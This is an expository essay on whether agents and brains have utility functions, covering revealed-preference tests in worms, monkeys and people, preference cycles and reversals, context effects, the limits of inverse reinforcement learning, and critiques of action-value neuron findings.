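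The argument for completeness is especially weak. Suppose someone can't rank a job in law against a job in medicine, and still can't when the law job pays an extra $1,000 a year. She might give up the better-paid law job for the medical job, and then give up the medical job for the same law job without the extra $1,000. But her preferences don't require the second swap, and she can avoid this loss by always refusing options that are worse than one she has already turned down.

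John Wentworth described a class of agents with incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Such an agent works like a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. Suppose one member cares only about food and the other only about safety. Option A offers 3 units of food and 1 of safety, option A− offers 2 and 1, and option B offers 1 and 3. The committee will swap A− for A, but one member will veto any swap between B and either A or A−. No single utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give B the same value as both A and A− while giving A a higher value than A−. Yet nobody can exploit the committee through a series of trades that brings it back to where it started with less of something its members value, because no trade ever leaves a member worse off.

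Wentworth and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members have a reason to give up their vetoes. Suppose half the offers cost 1 unit of food and bring 3 of safety, and the other half cost 1 unit of safety and bring 3 of food. If the members veto them all, they get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept both kinds, each gains 1 unit per offer on average. From then on, the agent chooses as if it were adding food and safety on one scale. The argument works only if the members can make binding agreements, and it is not obvious that an animal's hunger and fear can.

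Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that perfect consistency predicts very little by itself, because even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function over entire histories. We can conclude that a consistent agent will look for food or keep its money only if we assume that its preferences are about food or money. Experimenters make this kind of assumption when they choose which goods to offer.

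### A consistency test for shoppers and worms

Economists test for consistency by changing prices. Suppose a shopper spends $8 on fruit on each of two days:

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What she buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 3 oranges | $7 |
| Second day | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 |

On the first day she could have bought the second day's basket and had a dollar left for another apple. If more fruit is always better, she must like the first basket more than the second. On the second day she could have bought the first day's basket and another orange, so she must also like the second basket more than the first. No utility function can rank each basket above the other. Her choices would have been consistent if she had bought 4 apples and 2 oranges on the first day and 2 apples and 4 oranges on the second,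 because each basket would have cost $10 on the other day, more than she had to spend.

With more than two budgets, the test also rules out longer cycles of preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choices that pass the test satisfy what economists call the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A set of choices satisfies this axiom if and only if it fits some utility function that assigns higher numbers to larger amounts of a good.

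Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, gave this test to a worm with 302 neurons. They held each worm by its middle in a small chip, with its head free to swing between two streams of bacteria. Worms grow faster on one species, labeled H for high quality, than on the other, labeled M for medium. A worm swallows by pumping its throat, and electrodes recorded the pumps in each stream. The density of the bacteria stood in for price, because at half the density a worm needs twice as many pumps for the same amount of food. The worm could feed in only one stream at a time, so it had to trade one food off against the other.

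Across seven combinations of densities, the worms' average choices contained no violations. But each worm fed for only 12 minutes on a single combination, so the researchers never tested whether individual worms chose consistently across combinations. The seven combinations, or budgets, were also an easy test, which animals choosing at random would pass 87% of the time. Katzen and colleagues then used a curve fitted to the data to predict what worms would choose on a standard set of 11 budgets, which random choosers pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed, as did at least 98% of the data sets simulated by adding noise to the predictions. No worms were tested on the 11 budgets, so these results depend on the fitted curve.

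Katzen and colleagues also proved that an animal will always pass if it never gives a smaller share of its pumps to a food when that food becomes relatively denser. A worm that did the reverse could fail. Suppose H has a density of 1 and M a density of 2, and a worm uses 90% of its pumps on H. Per pump, it gets an average of 0.9 units of H and 0.2 of M. When the densities are swapped, it uses 90% of its pumps on M and gets 0.2 units of H and 0.9 of M. In each case, it could have got the amounts it chose in the other case with 65% of its pumps.

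A worm can avoid this mistake without calculating any utilities. The researchers suggest that neurons sensitive to smell shorten the head's swings into the worse food and lengthen its swings into the better food. They recorded from one type, AWC, which responded to changes in food quality but did not track the utility of what the worm ate. Other neurons might track it, but passing the test gives no reason to expect that, because a simple steering rule is enough to pass.

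The average choices also fit a utility function that economists use for human shoppers:

U = ( β·q_H^ρ + (1 − β)·q_M^ρ )^(1/ρ)

Here q_H and q_M are the amounts eaten, β is the weight on H, the better food, and ρ controls how well one food can replace the other. If β and ρ are both 0.5, two units of H alone have a utility of 0.5, while one unit of each food has a utility of 1. With ρ = 1, the two meals would be equally good. Training the worms on both foods raised β and ρ, meaning they gave more weight to H and cared less about mixing.

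The worms consistently ate some of each stream, whereas an animal that maximised its total food, its intake of H or its growth would have fed almost entirely from one. It's not clear what the worms gain from this. Katzen and colleagues suggest that they may benefit from variety, or may keep checking the other stream in case it improves. They also mention that a worm may be unable to reverse a swing of its head in time, in which case the fitted utility function partly describes a physical limit on the worm's movement.

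Worms' preferences between pairs of attractive smells are mostly transitive, but Katzen and colleagues note a considerable number of exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces such behaviour to single sensory neurons. Even in an animal this simple, a utility function that fits one kind of choice is therefore weak evidence about the animal's other choices.

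### Monkeys that choose again and again

A monkey can make thousands of choices, so researchers can compare its choices with one another. Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, let two rhesus monkeys choose on a touch screen between bundles of two drinks, such as blackcurrant juice and grape juice. The researchers kept one bundle fixed, added 0.1 ml of grape juice to the other, and adjusted its blackcurrant juice until the monkey chose each bundle half the time. They repeated this with different amounts to draw the monkey's indifference curves. One monkey would give up about twice as much blackcurrant juice as it gained in grape juice.

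For a given pair of drinks, none of these curves crossed. If two had crossed, they would have shared a bundle, so the monkey would have been indifferent between all the bundles on both curves, even where one bundle had more of both drinks than another. The curves also predicted choices that the researchers hadn't used to fit them. The monkeys' preferences were transitive and stayed consistent when the number of options changed. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes the same design with people, who chose between pairs of milkshakes delivered directly to their mouths.

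But the monkeys did not always make the same choice between the same two bundles. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues counted a bundle as preferred if the monkey chose it more than half the time, which is a weaker condition than the one for the shopper. In *Making sense of monkey business*, Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021) point out that studies of animals often fail to distinguish between several standards: an animal might maximise the same utility function in every choice, its choices might fit a utility function only on average, or it might maximise a different function each time.

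The fruit prices show how far apart these standards can be. Suppose a shopper has three moods, each a third of the time:

| Mood | Apples $1, oranges $2 | Apples $2, oranges $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keen on oranges | 2 apples, 3 oranges | 8 oranges |
| Keen on apples | 8 apples | 3 apples, 2 oranges |
| Wants as many pieces as possible | 8 apples | 8 oranges |
| Average purchase | 6 apples, 1 orange | 1 apple, 6 oranges |

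The purchases include the two baskets that conflicted before, so no single utility function fits them all. But the averages pass the test, because each average basket would cost $13 at the other prices. The choices made in each mood are also consistent with each other. Allen and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which capuchin monkeys traded tokens for food. They could reject the idea that a single utility function fits every choice, but they couldn't reject either of the weaker standards. They add that experiments on people usually ask for one choice per budget, so a monkey whose average choices pass hasn't passed the test that people take.

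Gambles are a harder test because expected utility theory also requires independence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first pair by four. If u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000), then 0.25 × u(3,000) must be more than 0.2 × u(4,000), so no expected utility function fits both choices.

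*Risky choice* reports tests of this type with three rhesus monkeys. They seldom reversed a preference, perhaps because they had so much practice with the gambles, but the strength of their preferences often changed in ways that violated independence. A model that weighted probabilities explained their choices better than expected utility did. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) found that the two species made comparable choices between gambles. Monkeys did comply with the continuity axiom in the tests reported in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021). Continuity and transitivity let us assign numbers to a monkey's preferences, but without independence we can't predict its choices between gambles by averaging those numbers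 by probability.

### Cycles in human preferences

Tversky set out to produce cycles in people's choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as a shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to ignore this small difference and take the larger prize, and so choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so people might choose e over a. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown this tendency in a first session and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight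 had cyclic preferences, if the gamble they chose more often in a pair counts as the one they preferred.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), by Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, challenged the use of majority choices to test whether preferences are transitive. Suppose a person ranks three gambles, from best to worst, as x, y, z a third of the time, y, z, x a third of the time, and z, x, y the rest of the time. She chooses x over y two thirds of the time, and does the same for y over z and z over x. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive at every moment.

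If her ranking is always transitive, the three proportions must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

because any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences. In the example, the sum is exactly 2. If each proportion were 75%, it would be 2.25, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce it. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that the data from many of them were consistent with transitive preferences that vary.

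Michael Birnbaum replied that proportions leave out which choices a person makes together. Someone who holds the cycle x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time, and the opposite cycle the rest of the time, makes each of those three choices two thirds of the time. She passes Regenwetter's test even though her preferences are never transitive. To distinguish her from someone with transitive preferences who produces the same proportions, researchers have to look at all three choices within each repetition of the experiment.

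So Tversky's results are poor evidence that people hold cyclic preferences at any one time. But Regenwetter's defence of transitivity gives little support to a stable utility function, because it allows a person's ranking to change from one choice to the next. The monkeys choosing between bundles met a stricter condition, since even their majority choices were transitive. Their drinks were familiar and plainly displayed, though, whereas Tversky designed his gambles to make people ignore a difference.

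### Choosing and pricing

People's preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.86.
- The long shot offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50, for an average of $3.85.

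Many people chose a safe bet over a long shot but asked a higher price to sell the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, such as weak incentives. They repeated the experiments with more controls in 1979, and people still reversed their preferences. Plott later worked on the monkey study, which used only choices.

A trader could exploit such a person. If she values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, the trader sells her the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $4, leaving her with a $2 loss. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people in this way in 1990, the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. This is some of the best evidence that losses can teach people to be consistent. But it took a trader who repeated the same trick right away, and few choices in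 life come with such quick and obvious feedback.

These people violate a condition called invariance, which Stevens (2010) illustrates with a simpler case. Someone who has a banana and an apple and must give one up should keep the fruit she would have picked if offered a choice. Preferences can violate invariance without forming a cycle. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in 1990 that only about a tenth of the reversals they studied came from intransitive preferences, and that most arose because people set too high a price on the long shot. Naming a price in money may draw attention to the size of the prize.

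Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people construct preferences when someone asks for them. Hayden and Niv use this proposal to argue against economic value in the brain. They argue that if people consulted one stored value for each bet, their choices and prices would match. The mismatch rules out a single value that people report accurately by every method. But people could still have a stored value that pricing distorts, perhaps because they start from the $16 prize and don't reduce it enough. To find such a person's utility function, a researcher would have to decide which of the person's answers to trust.

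### How a third option changes the choice between two

In Stevens's example of another condition, someone who prefers bananas to apples should still prefer them when a shop also sells watermelons. This condition, independence from irrelevant alternatives, fails if the brain scores each option relative to the others on offer. One theory of such scoring is divisive normalization. Many sensory neurons seem to work this way, with each neuron's response divided by the combined activity of its neighbours, which keeps firing rates within their limits. For three options with values V₁, V₂ and V₃, the response to option i is

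Rᵢ = K·Vᵢ / (σ + V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

where K sets the maximum response and σ is a constant that matters most when the values are small.

Suppose K is 100, σ is 2, and the two best options have values of 10 and 8. Without a third option, the responses are 1000/20 = 50 and 800/20 = 40, which differ by 10. A third option with a value of 5 raises the denominator to 25, so the responses fall to 40 and 32, which differ by 8. If the noise in this difference has a standard deviation of 10 in both cases, the best option has a stronger response than the second-best 84% of the time without the third option and 79% of the time with it. The third option therefore makes the choice between the other two less reliable, even if nobody picks it. A brain without noise would choose correctly in both cases, because the order of the responses doesn't change.

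Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported this effect in monkeys and people in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (2013). The people chose among three snacks. As the value of the worst snack rose, they became less likely to pick the best over the second best.

Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce the human result in two preregistered experiments, which they described in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives* (2020). One repeated the original study directly, and the other also tracked people's eyes. The value of the third snack had no reliable effect on how accurately people chose between the best two in either experiment, but people looked more at the third snack when it was valuable. Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied with their own analysis of the data,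 which they took to support normalization.

The failed replication makes normalization a doubtful explanation for people's choices among three snacks. It isn't direct evidence against the monkey results or against normalization in other parts of the brain. Under Gluth and colleagues' explanation, people still don't simply read off fixed values, because attention affects how evidence about each option builds up.

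A third option can also change how popular the other two are relative to each other. In Sripada's example, an employer chooses between candidate A, who has a good personality but a poor work ethic, and candidate B, who has the reverse. People choose each about half the time. Adding a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, reduces A's share to about a quarter and leaves B's at about half, so B goes from being as popular as A to being twice as popular.

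Walasek and Brown think such effects are hard to explain if the brain has a common currency, because a currency should fix how much personality is worth in terms of work ethic. Sripada replies that this objection applies only to expected utility theory, which summarises preferences that already satisfy the axioms. A common currency in the brain is a mechanism that produces preferences, and it can use values even if those preferences violate the axioms.

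He illustrates this with a version of decision field theory, the model of drifting attention that Sotala described. B gains on both rivals when the employer thinks about work ethic, and A and S both gain on B when she thinks about personality. Which of those two gains more depends on noise. B wins about half the time whether or not S applies, but when S does apply, A and S split the other half. Every step compares amounts of value on one scale, but the employer's relative preference for A and B depends on who else applied.

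Sripada's reply successfully defends the mechanism, but the example is less damaging to utility theory than he suggests. An employer who sometimes cares only about personality and sometimes only about work ethic would produce the same shares while maximising a utility function each time, which is the weaker standard that the capuchins met. Changing moods can't explain the effect of a decoy, however. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, can increase the share of people who choose A. If the employer prefers B to A in a given mood, she still prefers B after a worse version of A applies, so A's share could only stay the same or fall.

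Decision field theory can also explain the decoy effect. In this theory, options can suppress one another more strongly when they are similar, and as a result a clearly worse option similar to A boosts A. If a person's brain worked this way, a researcher who knew how much the person valued personality and work ethic would still need to know the full list of candidates to predict whom the person would hire.

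## Inferring a utility function from behaviour or recordings

Engineers can learn a chess program's goal by reading its code, but nobody can read a brain this way, so researchers have to infer a person's or an animal's utility function from behaviour or from recordings of neurons. A function that fits someone's choices may still not describe what they want, because people make mistakes and the function may fit those too.

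### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and learns a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for rewards that would explain it. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), the usual methods assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward function, apart from some random noise. In a common version, the noise follows the same rule as the choices of the robot in the kitchen, so the more often someone picks tea over coffee, the larger the gap between the values of the two drinks must be.

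Even if the assumption is correct, many reward functions can explain the same policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for a large family of them:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and h gives any number at all to each state. Suppose h is 10 for a hallway and 0 for every other room, and γ is 0.9. Compared with r, the new function r′ pays an extra 9 for entering the hallway and takes away 10 for leaving it. If the person leaves one step later, the loss of 10 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time she enters, so the two changes cancel out and she behaves the same under both functions.

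An observer can sometimes resolve this ambiguity by watching the same person somewhere else. Suppose a blue door leads from the lobby to the hallway in one building and to the kitchen in another. Under r′, she would get the extra 9 for going through the blue door in the second building without losing it later, so r and r′ predict different choices there. The paper cites a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant.

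### Three explanations of one choice

The proof applies to agents that choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). If she always picks tea over coffee, at least three pairs explain it:

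| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Tea |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Tea |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

A helper who wants to give her what she values should bring tea in the first case and coffee in the second, and needn't bother in the third.

Watching her in more situations doesn't help. If she picks coffee over water, the first explanation ranks tea above coffee above water, the second reverses the whole ranking, and the third adds "coffee if there is no tea". The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Asking her doesn't resolve it either, because her answer is one more action to explain.

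They also cite a result that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. In the example, the worst loss is 2, when the helper brings a drink worth −1 instead of one worth 1. A helper who chooses by tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever drink she prefers, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

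The second and third explanations seem absurd, but a preference for simple theories doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that explains a person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The pair whose planner ignores rewards is close to this minimum, since it consists of the policy plus a reward of 0 for everything. Also close to the minimum is the pair that combines a planner that picks the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, which is the function that fits any agent.

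A realistic pair of planner and reward function, which separates a person's values from her biases, probably needs a longer program than a planner that ignores rewards. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of a person's values has to specify how much of each price is due to bias, and her behaviour alone doesn't contain that information. Suppose her policy takes 1,000,000 bits, the planner that ignores rewards takes 1,000,050 and the realistic pair takes 1,010,000. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, as in AIXI, the realistic pair gets almost no weight.

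This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain a reward function and a planner, just as the shortest description of the planets' movements contains laws of physics. The realistic pair would then be about as simple as any other. But we still couldn't use simplicity to tell it from its mirror image, in which a planner with the opposite aim is paired with the opposite rewards, because reversing both takes only a few extra bits, and which of the two is shorter might depend on the programming language.

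The proofs assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language that describes the correct pair with a single 0, but only if they already knew the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that count running time, and these didn't remove the problem.

### Assumptions about the planner

People routinely judge what others want, and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and argue that an observer can't infer these assumptions from behaviour alone.

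The noise rule is one such assumption, but it fails when someone repeats the same mistake. Suppose a woman buys a doughnut whenever she passes a bakery, but picks a salad when she orders lunch a day ahead. An observer who treats mistakes as noise and mostly sees her at the bakery will conclude that she values doughnuts more. Now suppose she discounts hyperbolically, dividing each reward by 1 plus the delay in days. Suppose also that the doughnut brings a reward of 5 at once, and the salad brings a reward of 8 a day after she eats it. At the bakery, the doughnut is worth 5 to her and the salad 4. A day earlier, they are worth 2.5 and about 2.7. The same rewards explain both choices, and the salad's reward is higher. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed methods that infer an agent's preferences together with such biases.

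*More Than Irrational* (2025) instead assumes that people's memory is limited. Someone who buys milk when she already has plenty may have forgotten about it, and an assistant that estimates how much she remembers won't conclude that she wants to stockpile milk. This approach treats many apparent mistakes as sensible choices based on false beliefs. That is plausible for the milk, but it wouldn't explain the doughnuts if she remembers regretting the last one.

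An incorrect assumption about how an agent's behaviour relates to its rewards can lead an observer to infer the wrong rewards, even with unlimited data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and works out exactly which errors each model can tolerate. A later paper, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considers whether a policy can reveal an agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor all at once. In general it can't, but knowing one of them helps to find the others. For example, if we know that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, her choice of serves can reveal what she believes each serve will lead to. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers uncertainty about the agent's whole model of the world, and tries to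 establish which actions an observer can't rule out in a new situation.

An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users who may learn more from feedback that supports what they already believe. Watching them only partly identifies this bias, so the paper proposes testing for it by changing the rewards they receive. For example, a diner may return to one restaurant because its food is good or because she ignores its bad meals. The restaurant could test this by deliberately serving her several bad meals, since an unbiased diner would soon go elsewhere.

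These results show that an observer can infer a lot about someone's values after making an assumption about how she learns or plans. They don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because a planner that aims for the lowest reward would also leave the restaurant if bad meals had a higher reward than good ones.

### What a look inside could add

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent's internal workings might reveal its reward function when its behaviour can't. In their example, Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which Bob can beat only with four tens. She wants either to win money or to lose to Bob in order to flatter him, so the two possible reward functions are opposites. She calls his bet. One program she might be running estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls if it is below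 50%. Both programs call, but anyone reading the code can see that Alice is trying to win if she runs the first and to lose if she runs the second.

Reading the code works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stands for that, and neurons have no names. In a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a further rule for translating brain states into beliefs and preferences. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose to infer the brain's reward functions by combining inverse reinforcement learning with other methods, including neural networks trained on particular tasks. This would rule out more theories than behaviour alone, but researchers would still need a reliable way to recognise a value in a recording.

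### Action-value neurons that weren't

Many neuroscientists thought they had found neurons that represent the values of actions. In their experiments, an animal repeatedly chose between two actions, and the chance of reward for each changed between blocks of trials. The researchers used the animal's choices and rewards to estimate the value of each action on every trial. They classified a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing was significantly related to the value of one action but not the other. Studies of the striatum reported that between 10% and 40% of neurons met this criterion, depending on how strict the test was.

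Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this test to neurons that could not have encoded the action values in question. They simulated an animal that learned action values over four blocks totalling 174 trials on average, and compared its values with the firing of real and simulated neurons from elsewhere. They also simulated a second animal that learned only a policy. A little under 10% of neurons should pass the test by chance.

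| Neurons | Share classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that do encode an action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons whose firing rate drifts at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey doing an unrelated task | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats hearing tones | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, compared with values from simulated sessions | 43% |
| Simulated neurons that encode a policy learned without values | 38% |

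The basal ganglia are a group of brain structures that includes the striatum. The rats in that row were learning from rewards, but the values in the comparison came from simulated sessions unrelated to the rats.

Most of these false detections occur because action values and the firing of many neurons both change slowly, over tens of trials. The firing may drift because the animal is getting tired or full. Over four blocks, a drifting neuron will often happen to fire most when one action's value is high. The standard test treats each trial as independent evidence, so it counts one slow coincidence as dozens of separate agreements. Longer experiments don't solve the problem. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false detections did not fall.

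The test failed on the neurons in the last row for another reason. They belonged to an agent that learned by REINFORCE, like the robot at the fork, and stored a single number, which set its probability of choosing the first action. Researchers could still fit two action values to its choices, though the agent never computed any. A neuron that follows the probability of choosing the first action tends to fire more when that action's fitted value is high and less when the other's is high. But neurons are noisy, so often only one of these relationships reaches significance, and the test then treats the missing result as proof that the neuron is unrelated to the other value. If each relationship has a one in three chance of reaching significance, independently of the other, both will do so 11% of the time and exactly one 44% of the time. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found 14% and 38%.

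They proposed a stricter test to address slow change. A real action-value neuron should follow the values from its own session more closely than those from other sessions. The test still detected 29% of the simulated action-value neurons, and drifting neurons passed it only about as often as expected by chance. They then applied it to the basal ganglia recordings, this time using the rats' own action values. The standard analysis classified 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons, but only 3.6% passed the new test, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

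They found no earlier study of the striatum that avoided both problems, but they didn't conclude that the striatum has no action values. They reanalysed only one set of recordings, from the lower part of the basal ganglia, because the data from other important studies weren't public.

### Replies from the laboratory

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), who had reported action-value neurons, reanalysed their recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. They first simulated neurons whose activity was unrelated to value but changed about as slowly as that of the real neurons. The ordinary test classified more than 10% of these as action-value neurons, when it should have classified 5% that way. Four stricter tests, including Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's, did so for about 5%.

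In the real rat recordings, three of the four tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every region except the outer part of the upper striatum. The test that compares sessions found fewer, but still more than chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. Shin and colleagues think this test was too strict for their experiment because all their sessions had a similar sequence of blocks. Action values from different days therefore resembled one another, so the activity of a real action-value neuron could match another session's values almost as well as those from its own session.

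This answers the objection about slow change well, but is a weaker answer to the objection about policies. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had suggested looking at the sum and the difference of the two action values. If the values vary equally, a neuron that encodes only the policy should follow the difference and not the sum, while a neuron that encodes the first action's value should follow both. In rats, Shin and colleagues found that between 26% and 63% of the action-value neurons also followed the sum, depending on the region, and between 13% and 43% followed the difference. The signals for the sum were generally stronger, so these neurons as a group don't encode only a policy.

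But a neuron whose activity varies with some mixture of the two values doesn't have to be part of a system that compares them. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that researchers would first have to decide which mixtures count as an action value, and that the brain might use something else, such as the ratio of the values.

Researchers have continued to report action-value neurons. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* describes recordings of 5,109 units in the striatum of eight mice, and reports that stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some of those units. This is good evidence that dopamine neuron activity caused the signals, but whether they are action values or parts of a policy depends on the distinctions discussed earlier.

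### Neuroscience on a microchip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried a wide range of neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, and the simulation reproduces all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded the chip while each one started up.

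They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, and none is specialised for a game, but a researcher who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that one was specialised for Donkey Kong.

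Jonas and Kording then treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a neuron might respond to the value of a juice, but none of those shown in the paper had a direct role in setting that brightness. Averaging the activity in different areas of the chip produced rhythms like those in brains. A method for finding which areas influence others got some connections right and missed at least one. Another method, which looks for a few patterns that summarise all the activity, found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip works.

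Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ greatly from processors and that their experiment used the methods naively. Starting up three games uses only a few of the chip's functions, and they think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition. A researcher who already suspected that the chip contained an adding circuit could also have designed a test for it. The study is therefore stronger evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis than against every use of these methods.

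### Agents without values as a test of methods

An artificial agent built without values can show whether a method detects values that aren't there. Researchers give the agent the same task as the animal, record its internal numbers, add realistic noise and run the usual analysis. They can then compare the results with those from an agent that does compute action values. Under the standard test, 42% of neurons with action values passed, as did 38% of neurons with only a policy, so a pass is almost no evidence for one over the other. In an experiment that mixed the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, 32% of action-value neurons and 5% of policy neurons passed Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's test of the sum and difference, so a pass on that test is about six times as likely from an action-value neuron.

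One agent that passes a test without action values disproves the claim that only a system with action values can pass it, even if the agent stores a single number and no animal learns that way. It is harder to estimate how often the test will go wrong in a particular brain, because that depends on how the neurons behave, as the difference between motor and auditory cortex shows. This is why Shin and colleagues adjusted their simulated neurons to drift about as much as their real ones.

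The same approach would help test Hayden and Niv's objection that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex may only appear to encode economic value. Researchers could train an actor without a critic to choose between juices, then count how many of its units would be classified as offer value or chosen value cells.

Inverse reinforcement learning from behaviour alone can't show whether an agent has a preference. A programmer could write an agent that always picks tea and has no reward function, then give its choices to an inverse reinforcement learning program. If the program assumes noisy rationality, it will output a strong preference for tea, as it would for a person who loves tea.

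## What must hold before a toy-agent result applies to a brain

A result proved from choices alone applies equally to a program that always picks tea and a person who always picks it because she loves it. A proof that an agent will switch to coffee when its forecast of how tea tastes gets worse also assumes that the forecast guides the agent's choice. The program makes no forecast, so this result doesn't apply to it. It applies to the person only if such a forecast guides her choice.

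### Choices and mechanisms

A choice-level result has premises only about what an agent chooses. For example, Katzen and colleagues proved which feeding patterns always pass the consistency test, and we can check whether their proof applies to a crab just by watching how the crab feeds. A mechanism-level result has a premise about the agent's parts. AlphaZero's search tolerates errors in its forecasts because it averages many of them, so we can expect the same tolerance from a brain only if some part of the brain also averages forecasts.

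People often disagree about which kind of result they need. Commenters on Wei Dai's forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* discussed a dog that stops barking after someone pokes it with a hot poker for barking. A defender of utility models thought that the dog still values avoiding pain and now believes that barking leads to pain. A critic thought it simpler to suppose that the poke weakened the connections leading to a "barking" neuron, a change that is not clearly a belief or a value. The defender replied that nobody expects to cut open an animal and find a utility function, and that the model only has to match the animal's behavior.

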